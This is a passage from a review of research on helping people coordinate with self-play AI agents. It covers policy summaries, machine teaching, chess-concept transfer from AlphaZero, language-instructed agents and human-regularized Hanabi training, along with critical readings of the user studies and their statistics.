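Here $P_S(a \mid s)$ is the probability the program gave to the action the agent took. The score would be about −0.11 if this probability were always 0.9, and about −0.69 if it were always 0.5. There are too many possible sets of clips to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searches for a good one by repeatedly mixing clips from the best sets so far.

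Menkes and colleagues describe a weakness in their score. They imagine a car that occasionally changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. A supervisor doesn't need to see this, because it affects neither safety nor travel time. But the score gives every state the same weight, so an empty road counts as much as a near-collision. Another of their scores gives more weight to situations with uncertain outcomes, but they have not yet tested it with people.

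Their user study used a simulated motorway. The agent drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy that relied on a single action, such as accelerating. The 160 participants watched five episodes from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. People who had seen the high-scoring summary did better on the five pairs that had a right answer ($p = 0.02$).

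The study is good evidence that the choice of examples affects whether people notice a flaw. It does not measure the benefit of seeing a summary over seeing none, because every participant saw one. Participants also never took control themselves, and Menkes and colleagues left real collaboration to future work.

In an earlier pilot, people saw a summary of one agent and then had to pick that agent out from several others. If the summary contained a collision, they tended to choose scenes with collisions and overlooked differences in speed and lane changes. This is a concern for HIGHLIGHTS as well, because it selects moments when a mistake would have serious consequences.

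### Examples that rule out wrong guesses

HIGHLIGHTS does not account for what the viewer already believes. Machine teaching uses a model of how the learner draws conclusions to find examples that would lead this learner to the right one. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) discusses a learner that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. People seem to teach with such a learner in mind. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people demonstrate a task differently when they want to teach it than when they are just doing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning programs also learned better from the teaching demonstrations.

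A taxi task from Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, shows how the elimination works. A robot delivers a package on a small grid, and both moving and crossing mud cost it points. Suppose each move costs 1 point and a muddy square costs an extra $m$. The viewer thinks that $m$ could be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the true value is 3. The teacher can choose from these demonstrations:

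- *There is no mud nearby.* The robot takes the shortest path, as it would for any value of $m$. This rules out nothing.
- *Two extra moves would avoid the mud.* The robot goes round, so $m$ must be more than 2. This rules out 1.
- *Four extra moves would avoid the mud.* The robot drives through it, so $m$ must be less than 4. This rules out 5, 7 and 9.

A teacher that always picks the most informative demonstration would show the four-move detour and then the two-move detour, after which 3 is the only value left.

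Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, applied this idea to a simulated self-driving car that weighs safety against speed. On an empty motorway a cautious car and an aggressive one behave identically, so a passenger learns nothing. If the car speeds up to merge in front of another vehicle, the passenger learns a good deal about its priorities. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights the car gives to its goals and $\xi_i$ for the path it takes in example $i$. After $n$ examples the viewer's belief is

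$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

A perfect reasoner sets $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$ to 1 if the path is the best one for those weights and to 0 otherwise. One example can then eliminate a guess permanently, as in the taxi task. Real people cannot tell a perfect path from a nearly perfect one, so Huang and colleagues also tried more forgiving models of the viewer. In some of these, a guess becomes less likely the further its best path is from the one shown, rather than being eliminated.

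Researchers used each model to choose up to ten examples, then tested how well people anticipated the car in new situations. One forgiving model worked significantly better than the perfect reasoner, and the other forgiving models did about as well as the perfect reasoner. People also did better when the examples covered everything the car might do, including braking to merge behind another vehicle. Combining a forgiving model with this full coverage gave the best results.

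Later work on teaching robot policies measures "regret", the reward a robot would lose by following the path a person predicted instead of its own. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), people did worse on easy tests and better on difficult ones when the demonstrations were chosen with their likely beliefs in mind. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) added tests, feedback and extra lessons for people who made mistakes, which cut regret by 43% compared with a baseline.

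Narayan tried to improve on demonstrations with tests and feedback. Of 39 participants, some only predicted the robot's path, others also explained their answers, and a third group explained and corrected a wrong path. Thirty took another test a day or so later. The groups did not differ significantly on either test. The thesis reports better retention in the two groups that gave explanations, but this trend was not significant either. With 12 to 14 people in each group at the start, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

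Of the 25 people who had to give explanations, 15 reasoned mostly about costs and rewards, and they generally predicted the robot better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. This fits the kind of learner that machine teaching assumes. Narayan acknowledges that it may also mean that people who are good at such puzzles tend to think this way.

However, a person can know an agent's goal without knowing its conventions. In the lever game, both players know they want to match, but not which lever to pull. To teach a convention, the teacher would have to treat the possible conventions as the guesses to rule out, as with the clip that rules out seven of eight. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Narayan needed to do this, because their robots acted alone or among cars that followed fixed paths.

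### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Strong but unfamiliar play is harder to teach, since a viewer may see every move and still miss the idea. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether top chess players could learn such ideas from examples. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess through self-play.

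The researchers first looked for positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was clearly stronger, so these positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, the search procedure supplied AlphaZero's chosen line of play and some inferior alternatives.

AlphaZero's network represents every position internally as a long list of numbers, $z$. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights, $v$, that gave the preferred line a higher total than an inferior one at every step $t$:

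$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign a worse one. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets most of the weights to zero and keeps the concept simple. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Each $v$ is a candidate concept, and positions that satisfy its conditions serve as examples of it.

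Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so they had to pass two filters:

- *Teachability.* The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in a concept's positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
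- *Novelty.* They checked whether they could reconstruct $v$ more accurately from the network's representations of AlphaZero's games than from its representations of human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

The novelty filter compares patterns inside AlphaZero's network, so its measure of novelty may differ from a chess player's. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept may combine familiar principles and be new only in how it applies them.

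Four grandmasters took part. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* thanks them by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. They first tried about four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

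| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept about provoking a weakness for later use. In an early puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move meant that White could later give up the queen and still stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

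A concept about gaining space instead of winning back material was harder to learn. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before being taught the concept, but missed AlphaZero's move in a new position afterwards.

Four people are a very small sample, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who went without the teaching or studied unrelated positions. The participants may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers raise. When the researchers trained the earlier version of AlphaZero, they used random positions to check for this kind of general effect, but they did not repeat that comparison with people.

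Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Those results would imply a standard error of at least 0.3 between concepts, so the average gain is probably less certain than it appears.

### From watching an agent to working with it

The Pac-Man agents had no partner, and the grandmasters solved their puzzles alone. A person teamed with an agent needs to know how it will respond to them, but self-play clips from a cooperative game would show only how it responds to a copy of itself. For example, every self-play clip of Sarkar and colleagues' agent would show onions arriving from the right, so viewers wouldn't be warned that the agent may fail when onions come from the left.

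The importance scores also fail to account for partners who play differently from the agent. In Coordination Ring, two copies of the agent that both go round clockwise never meet head-on. A person needs to know what the agent does when the two of them meet that way, but HIGHLIGHTS cannot select a moment that never occurs in the simulated games. Even if it did occur, the action values would still be based on the partner behaving like a copy from then on.

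Supporters of policy summaries can reasonably reply that a frozen policy still reacts to its partner, so a designer could take the clips from games with a human model, such as Carroll and colleagues' clone, or from recorded games with people. The designer would need to recalculate the action values for the new partner, which seems feasible because Menkes and colleagues estimated an agent's values from recorded play alone. The summary might then include two clips of the same corridor, one in which the partner steps aside and one in which they don't. Its quality would depend on how closely the human model resembled the person watching.

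Viewers could also test situations of their own choosing. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try a move and see AlphaZero's reply, and Amir and Amir planned tools for exploring what an agent does in different states. Someone preparing to play with an agent could use such a tool to see what happens if they go the other way round the kitchen. But the more they explore, the closer this comes to learning through repeated play, and the less time it saves.

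None of these user studies measured how many points a person and an agent earned together after the person had seen the examples. Amir and Amir asked people to choose an agent, Huang and colleagues and Narayan both asked them to predict what an agent would do, and Menkes and colleagues asked them when they would take over. People who do better on these tasks may not work better with an agent. Menkes and colleagues cite experiments in which people worked better with an AI system once they understood its errors, and others in which explaining an AI system's advice did not always help.

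A person who understands a strategy must also be able to use it while playing. HatBot's system, for example, would require a lot of mental arithmetic every turn. In the chess study, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the grandmasters fell back on strategies they knew better.

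## The view that the strategy has to be explained

The grandmasters in the chess study saw AlphaZero's moves but were not told the idea behind them. They had to work out the rule themselves, as anyone who learns from clips must. Some researchers think designers should instead state the rule in words, diagrams or signals that people can read.

### What examples leave open

Suppose a Hanabi clip shows a player receiving the hint "red" about their newest card and then playing it. The player may be following the rule "play any card that a colour hint touches", "play any card that any hint touches", or "play the newest card after a red hint". A one-sentence explanation would tell the viewer which rule it is, while more clips could narrow it down only if someone chose them well and the viewer drew the right conclusion.

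Clips of teamwork have a further problem, because each partner's behaviour depends on the other's. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pandya, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two friends carrying boxes out to a van. Neither can carry a box and open a door at the same time, so they stop briefly to agree on a plan. A clip of one friend holding the door would not show whether that friend always holds it or did so only because the other was already carrying a box.

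In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) add that people find a strategy easier to follow if they can sum it up in a few words. The level 5 Hanabi agent's rule about colour hints, for example, fits in one sentence. A short description helps less when a strategy consists of many unrelated habits, since it would leave most of them out.

### Describing the possible team strategies

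Pandya and colleagues developed a method that finds the different ways a team can do a task and describes each one. It starts from recordings of the whole team, which may come from people or from a program that solves the task many times. The method has three steps:

- *Group the recordings.* A clustering program puts similar recordings together, and each group counts as one strategy. The program chooses the number of groups by checking how well each recording fits its own group compared with the nearest other one.
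- *Find the landmarks.* A landmark is a situation that every recording in a group passes through, such as "one player is on the upper button and the other is holding the upper jewel". For the first landmark, the researchers looked for the point at which the strategies begin to diverge.
- *Add text.* The researchers translated the landmarks into plain descriptions and asked ChatGPT to say in under 15 words what happened between one landmark and the next.

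They tested the method on two computer games. In the maze game, a person and a robot each had to collect a jewel and take it to an exit. The jewels were behind doors, and each door stayed open only while one player stood on a button. A strategy therefore specified who fetched which jewel and who held the door open. In the navigation game, a person and two robots had to cross an open space without colliding. The researchers ran a program that solves this game from 500 slightly different starting positions, and the solutions fell into three groups.

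The maze robot used a planner, not a self-play policy. The planner moved it from landmark to landmark, guessed which strategy the person had chosen, and went along with that strategy, since the team could not otherwise finish. Pandya and colleagues had first tried a policy learned from recordings of pairs of people, but in a pilot it finished the task with only a quarter of the participants under one of the strategies.

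The researchers recruited 49 people and analysed data from 43 in each game. One group saw pictures of the landmarks with text, another saw a video that paused at each landmark to show the text, a third saw the plain video, and a fourth received no explanation. After one game, the robot took the participants through the remaining strategies. They then played with a new robot that picked a strategy at random and did not announce it.

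In the first maze game, both landmark groups finished significantly faster than the group without an explanation ($p < 0.01$ for each). The plain video did not make people significantly faster. In the navigation game, all three kinds of explanation helped, perhaps because the players only had to avoid one another. Explanations also led people to try more strategies, though the plain video had no significant effect on this in the maze. People who received no explanation tended to repeat whatever had happened in their first game.

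This is good evidence that an explanation helps at the start. The evidence that text and landmarks work better than a clip is weaker, because the results for the landmark video and the plain video did not differ significantly. The groups were also small, with 7 to 14 people each. The maze robot would follow the person, which protected people who had misunderstood the plan, so explanations might matter more with a frozen self-play policy.

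With the new robot, the groups did equally well. Pandya and colleagues suggest that by then everyone had practised enough to cope with any of the strategies. If so, the explanation mainly saved points in the early rounds, when people usually have the most adapting to do.

### Giving both partners the same instruction

Hu and Sadigh wrote a description of the policy and then trained the agent to follow it. The usual approach is to train an agent first and then look for a description of its policy.

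A game called Say-Select illustrates the idea. Five balls lie in front of Alice and Bob, some worth +1 point and the rest −1. Alice can see the values but may only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob is blindfolded and either picks a ball or ends the game. Each ball he picks goes back on the table and is then worth −1. People would probably expect "3" to mean ball 3, and a repeated number to mean that no good balls are left. But there are 120 ways to match five numbers to five balls, and nothing in self-play favors the one people expect.

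The researchers gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner". A language model, a program that predicts text, then estimated how well each action fitted the instruction. In the version of their method called instructQ, the agent chooses the action

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid \tau, \text{instruction}) \right]$$

Here $Q$ is the action value, $\tau$ is what the agent has observed so far, $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model's estimate and $\lambda$ sets how much the instruction counts. Suppose two actions both have a value of 1, the language model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Their totals are about 0.94 and 0.25, so the agent picks the action that fits the instruction. It would pick the other action only if its value were more than about 0.69 higher. The instruction therefore determines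 which of several equally good conventions the agent uses, but can't easily lead it to make a very bad move. In Say-Select, all ten training runs produced the natural code.

Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions for agents playing Hanabi. One told the agent to play the cards its partner had pointed out by colour, and the other told it to play those pointed out by number. Making the strategy easy to describe barely lowered the score. The resulting agents averaged 23.78 and 23.92 points with copies of themselves, compared with 23.96 for an agent trained the same way without an instruction.

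Ten people then played with three agents in random order. They played with the agent that had no instruction, with one of the two instructed agents without seeing its instruction, and with the other after reading its instruction. A lost game counted as zero.

| Agent | Average score | Games lost | Average of the games not lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Instructed, but the person did not see the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
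| Instructed, and the person read the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column follows from the other two. Teams that finished the game scored about the same in every condition, so the instruction seems to have helped mainly by preventing misunderstandings that ended the game early.

Some of the strongest evidence for explaining a strategy comes from comparing the two instructed conditions. The agents were trained by the same method, and people did well with them only after reading the rule. Training the agent to use a natural convention did not help by itself. People also rated the agents as more predictable and trustworthy after reading the instruction.

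However, the study was very small, with ten people playing one game in each condition. Hu and Sadigh also wrote no description of the uninstructed agent, which used a mixture of colour and number hints, so nobody knows how much a description would have helped. All the agents started from a policy that took hints literally, whereas an agent trained by ordinary self-play might have had stranger habits to describe.

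### Explaining decisions during play

An instruction that people read before the game doesn't distract them during play, but explanations given as the agent makes its decisions take up their attention. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested whether these explanations are worth that attention.

In their task, a person and an agent work together on a house in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them. The house has 89 pieces, including planks, stone, doors and stairs. Only the person can build it, while the agent collects materials, makes some of the tools and parts, and leaves what it can spare in a chest.

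The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as a set of decision trees, which choose an outcome by asking a short series of questions. One tree guesses whether the person is building, chopping or crafting. Another uses this guess to choose the agent's next job, and changes as the house progresses. Each tree has only four possible outcomes. People saw one of three displays:

- *No explanation.* As in the other conditions, they could watch the game from the agent's point of view.
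- *A status explanation.* A short phrase gave the agent's current choice, such as "Chop Birch Wood".
- *A decision-tree explanation.* The whole tree appeared on the screen, with the branch the agent was using highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded games and answered questions every two minutes. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the agent was making its current decision, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next. Neither helped them report what was happening in the game, which they could already see.

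In the second experiment, 30 people who had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours first built the house alone, and the researchers used their times to divide them into 17 experts and 13 novices. Each person then built it with the agent three times, once with each display. They believed they were working with three different agents, but the policy was the same every time.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status explanation than with either the tree or no explanation. The tree gave them no clear advantage over no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with an explanation. They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing as well as its own choice of job. So the display that best helped viewers predict the agent did not help either group work with it.

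Paleja and colleagues think the experts lost more time by reading than they gained from understanding the agent better. The agent was designed to be cooperative, and experts may have found its behaviour natural already. This limits what the result implies about self-play agents, whose strategies people are less likely to guess. The researchers also divided people into experts and novices only after noticing two clusters in the building times, so a new study needs to confirm the difference between the groups.

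In the kitchen task with eight conventions, the points lost to reading a display can eventually exceed the points it saves. Suppose the display reveals the agent's convention in time for the first round, but reading it lowers the team's score by 1 point every round. If the person would otherwise use blind trial and error, the display saves 35 points on average, so its benefit is gone after 35 rounds. If the person could have seen each mismatch anyway, it saves only 8.75 points and is a net loss by the ninth round. Switching it off after the first round would keep nearly all of the benefit.

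### Turning a strategy into advice

A person may also want to know what to change in their own play. Kantack, Cohen and colleagues (2021) tried to produce such advice for Hanabi players in *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability*.

Their agent, developed at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, judges every action by twelve factors that intermediate players had suggested. They include the chance of playing a card that fits and the chance of discarding a card safely. The value of action $i$ is

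$$y_i = \mathbf{h}_i \cdot \mathbf{w} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} h_{ik} w_k$$

Here $h_{ik}$ is the expected effect of the action on factor $k$, and $w_k$ is the importance of that factor. The agent takes the legal action with the highest value and doesn't look further ahead. The twelve weights therefore contain its whole strategy.

The researchers found one set of weights by having copies of the agent play together. They fitted another set to 376 decisions by one of the paper's authors, and the resulting "human-like" agent chose the same action as this person 64.2% of the time. Three of the weights are enough to show how the strategies can differ:

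| Factor | Human-like weight | Self-play weight |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a card that fits | 1 | 11 |
| Playing a card that does not fit, with at least two lives left | −1 | −1 |
| Discarding a card that is not the last useful copy | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose a player can either play a card with a 20% chance of fitting or make a safe discard, and none of the other factors apply. With the human-like weights, playing the card is worth $0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.6$ and discarding is worth 0.1, so the player discards. With the self-play weights, playing is worth $0.2 \times 11 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.4$ and discarding is worth 0.8, so the player plays the card. The advice would be to put more weight on getting cards played.

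Kantack and colleagues prefer this kind of correction to a list of the agent's weights because people seem to misjudge their own weights. The agent's first weights came from what people believed about human play, and the researchers had to change them considerably before the agent could predict real decisions. A player told to value safe discards at 0.8 may not know whether that is more or less than they do now, so "value them more" is easier to act on.

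To generate advice, the program looks for the smallest change to the agent's weights that would make it choose as the person did. Reversing this change gives the corrections for the person. The program then drops the corrections that matter least, so the person has only a few to remember.

Kantack and colleagues tested the method on a copy of the self-play agent after raising its weight for safe discards from 0.8 to 10. The copy learned to imitate the recorded human decisions, and after 40 rounds of corrections it matched 68% of those decisions. This shows that the corrections can bring one strategy closer to another. The study did not show that people's play improved, because nobody received the advice. A person could not apply 40 rounds of small numerical changes, and might not improve by applying one.

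The advice also depends on the twelve factors covering what matters. None of them could represent a code such as "red means your newest card is playable", so the method would miss one of the main habits that make self-play agents hard to follow. Different weights can lead to the same choices, as when all twelve are doubled. When the altered copy learned from the corrections, some weights that had matched the original agent's changed, so a single correction may not identify a real mistake.

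### Messages that people can learn to read

Some agents can send messages but have to invent their own code during self-play. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, looked for a training method that would make such a code easier for people to learn.

In one of Karten and colleagues' games, a lost child on a 9-by-9 grid sends a message to a parent, who has to find the child within 20 steps. The agents learned a small set of "prototypes", which are points in an abstract space, rather than giving each message its own unrelated symbol as the simplest code does. They used nine prototypes, each for a different patch of the grid. Prototypes close together in the space tended to refer to neighbouring patches, so a person who has learned what one message means can make a reasonable guess at what another means.

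The researchers compared the two codes in an experiment with 76 people, after excluding 30 others. Everyone saw the messages as numbered buttons in the same arrangement. For people using prototypes, the positions of the buttons reflected their meanings. For the others, the researchers shuffled the meanings. Each person played 20 games as the parent and 20 as the child.

Teams using prototypes needed 12.74 steps on average, compared with 13.64 for teams using the unrelated symbols ($p = 0.017$). Most of the benefit came when the person was the child and chose which message to send (13.09 steps against 14.54). When the person was the parent and interpreted the agent's message, the difference was not significant. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn to send messages in the agent's code better than it supports the claim that the new code helps them understand the agent.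 People made decisions faster with experience, but Karten and colleagues did not observe a direct improvement in team performance over the 20 games.

Their other experiment tested how often agents should send messages. A person drove a car through a junction with several cars controlled by agents, and none of the drivers could see the others. A program translated the agents' messages into warning triangles on the person's screen, so the person did not have to learn the code. The agents had trained to send messages all the time, about half the time or about 30% of it.

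People got through without a collision in 74.6% of trials with constant messages, 80.1% with the middle setting and 79.1% with the fewest messages. They reacted fastest with the middle setting, averaging 0.98 seconds, compared with 1.12 for constant messages and 1.16 for the fewest. Karten and colleagues think frequent messages overload people, while very infrequent ones are hard to remember. The difference in success was statistically significant ($p = 0.026$), but the test treated 2,408 trials by 126 people as independent. Trials by the same person tend to be alike, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

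### Explanations that mislead or get in the way

Critics of this approach argue that an explanation may misrepresent the policy, distract the person or arrive too late to use. Most of these studies addressed the risk of misrepresentation in how they built their agents. In the Minecraft study, the decision trees on the screen were the agent's policy. Pandya and colleagues' maze robot followed the landmarks that people had seen. Hu and Sadigh trained their agents on the instruction, then checked over 1,000 games that the agents relied mainly on the right kind of hint.

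An ordinary self-play network has no such description, so somebody has to infer one from its behaviour. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but may invent parts of it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) first approximates the policy with a decision tree, then gives the language model the tree's path for a particular situation to put into words. The language model invented far fewer statements this way than when it was given other descriptions of the agent's behaviour. But because the tree is an approximation, an explanation can describe it correctly and still be wrong about the network.

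Even an accurate explanation can mislead. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied an Overcooked agent with two parts. A "manager", trained by self-play, chooses a job such as fetching an onion, and a "worker" carries it out. The explanations reported the manager's choice, for example with "Now I'll" followed by the name of the job.

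The manager could change its choice at every timestep, which was ten times a second. In a pilot, people could not follow a message for every choice, so the researchers limited the messages to useful moments, such as when the person was in the way, and left at least six seconds between them. The manager could therefore change its choice at least 60 times between messages. One participant noticed that the agent would announce one job and then do another. The message had correctly reported the manager's choice when it was sent, but the participant had understood it as a plan.

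In the experiment, 38 people each played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 read them as text and 10 heard them through a computer voice. People without explanations scored 125 points on average and the others 114, but this difference was not significant ($p = 0.136$). Scores rose faster with explanations, by 9.3 points a game compared with 4.6, but this difference was not significant either ($p = 0.087$).

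Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. The averages could also mean that the explanations distracted people at first and that they then caught up. If the averages cover all four games, the straight-line trend rises from about 118 points to about 132 without explanations, and from about 100 to about 128 with them. The study was too small to decide between these possibilities, since it could reliably detect only large effects. Most participants were also experienced gamers, and experienced players were the ones who lost time in the Minecraft study.

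Several people in the text group did not notice the messages until later games. One said they had been watching the middle of the screen, while the text was at the bottom. People in the voice group noticed the messages, but rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for text and 4.7 for no explanation. Fernandes and Sardinha think speech made people expect a committed partner, which the constantly changing manager could not be. Irritation with a computer voice could also have lowered the ratings.

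People may also believe they have understood an explanation when they haven't. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), 100 people used different kinds of explanation to work out the goal of a Pac-Man agent. Their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and they were often highly overconfident. Their ratings of how easy an explanation was to understand were unrelated to whether they got the goal right. This is a reason to discount the favourable ratings in the Minecraft study, where people judged the agent with the full decision tree to be more intelligent and a better teammate, although seeing the tree had not made either group faster.

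Explanations also differ in the information they give. Karten and colleagues cite experiments with Ms. Pac-Man and a simple strategy game in which observers could not predict the agent's next action better than chance. The explanations showed, for instance, which parts of the screen had influenced a decision. This kind of information does not give people a rule they can apply in a new situation. *BXRL* (2026) argues for explaining an agent's recurring patterns of behaviour, a level between single actions and the whole policy, but accepts that nobody has yet established whether such explanations improve people's understanding.

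Supporters can answer much of the criticism about distraction by giving the explanation before play begins, as Hu and Sadigh did. Explanations during play may still help if people can understand them at a glance. Fernandes and Sardinha cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which coordination improved when a separate network predicted an Overcooked agent's next moves and displayed them on screen.

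Knowing the agent's next job may not be enough. One participant who heard the spoken explanations told Fernandes and Sardinha that they could not really coordinate with the agent because they had no way to tell it to act differently. The participant wanted to divide up the work with the agent.

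## The view that training should make the agent fit people

The Overcooked player who could not tell the agent to act differently had to adapt to it. Clips and explanations can make that easier, but each new user still has to watch or read them and learn the agent's habits. Many researchers would rather change the agent, which a developer can do once for all users.

### Paying the cost once

In the kitchen task with eight conventions, a person using blind trial and error loses 35 points on average, so the total loss grows with each new user. If a developer retrains the agent to follow whichever convention its partner uses, most of this loss disappears for all users.

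Retraining an agent to fit people may weaken its strategy. Suppose the retrained agent earns half a point less per round than the original would with someone who had mastered it. A person who would have lost 35 points while learning to work with the original is better off with the retrained agent for the first 70 rounds and worse off after that. The case for retraining is therefore strongest when people use an agent briefly or when early failures are dangerous. Retraining need not weaken the strategy if it changes only arbitrary conventions.

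Researchers who accept this argument disagree about whether the developer needs recordings of people playing. Carroll and colleagues trained their human-aware agent with a model that imitated human players. Some later researchers tried to make better use of human data, and others tried to do without it.

### Penalising moves that people would not make

An agent that trains with a clone can learn to exploit the clone's flaws. It may find an odd move that happens to make the clone play slightly better but would only confuse a person. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, tried to prevent this with a penalty for straying from human play. Their Hanabi agent, piKL3, learns to choose the action

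$$a = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid \tau) \right]$$

This rule has the same form as the one Hu and Sadigh used to make an agent follow an instruction, but a clone of human players replaces the language model. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to human play.

Suppose a secret code is worth 20.5 points and a natural hint is worth 20.2. The clone gives the natural hint a probability of 0.6 and the code a probability of 0.001. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are about 20.15 for the natural hint and 19.81 for the code, so the agent gives the natural hint. It would use the code only if the code were worth at least 0.64 points more than the natural hint.

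The researchers built the agent in three steps:

- *Model players of different strengths.* They first trained a clone on about 240,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. A search program then looked for better moves than the clone's, with a penalty for moves the clone was unlikely to make. By varying $\lambda$ from about 1 to 10, they produced models that ranged from average players to very strong ones.
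- *Train the agent with these models.* The agent learned a best response to them, with a small penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) to settle close calls in favour of the human-like move.
- *Search again during play.* Before each move, the program simulated how the game might continue. This was meant to catch serious mistakes in situations the agent had not met in training.

The penalty lowered the human models' scores. Two copies playing together averaged 22.66 points with the weakest penalty and 21.81 with the strongest, while the best agents trained without human data score about 24 with their copies. But even the models with the strongest penalty scored higher than the plain clone, which averaged 19.72, so they could stay close to human play and still correct many human mistakes.

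Hu and colleagues then recruited 56 testers, who each played one game with piKL3, one with an agent trained on the plain clone and one with a human expert. Nobody knew who their partner was, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal that they were AIs. A lost game scored zero.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the agent trained on the plain clone | With piKL3 |
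|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The first row includes two newcomers. The difference between the agents was not significant. Both agents had higher average scores than the human experts, but the standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so this lead is uncertain too. The experts excelled only with one another, probably because they knew the same published conventions.

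In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the other agent ($p = 0.097$), and reached a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the other agent ($p = 0.058$). Both differences favour piKL3, but neither is significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not test the three steps separately, so any advantage might come from the search or the better human models rather than the penalty.

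### Whether one human model can stand for everybody

Few tasks have 240,000 recorded games. Generating the improved training data also took 500 graphics processors 42 hours. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), which tests Hanabi agents with human-like stand-ins built from a large collection of games, calls for methods that make better use of limited human data. It also acknowledges that the stand-ins still need to be checked in games between people and AI agents.

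A second problem is that an average of many players may resemble none of them, however much data it is based on. Suppose half of all cooks always go clockwise and the other half always go anticlockwise. A clone that learns only these overall frequencies will pick a direction at random each round. Whatever the agent does, it will match this clone half the time, so it gains nothing by noticing which way its partner went before. With the actual cooks, an agent that guessed in the first round and then copied its partner's last direction would match in 9.5 of ten rounds on average, instead of five.

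A clone that remembers the game so far, like the one behind piKL3, can avoid this mistake if it has seen enough games of each kind. Because a clone averages over the recorded players, it also tends to play at the middling level of most of them, which is why Hu and colleagues built models of several strengths. But all of these models stayed close to the same clone, so they probably differed more in skill than in the conventions they followed.

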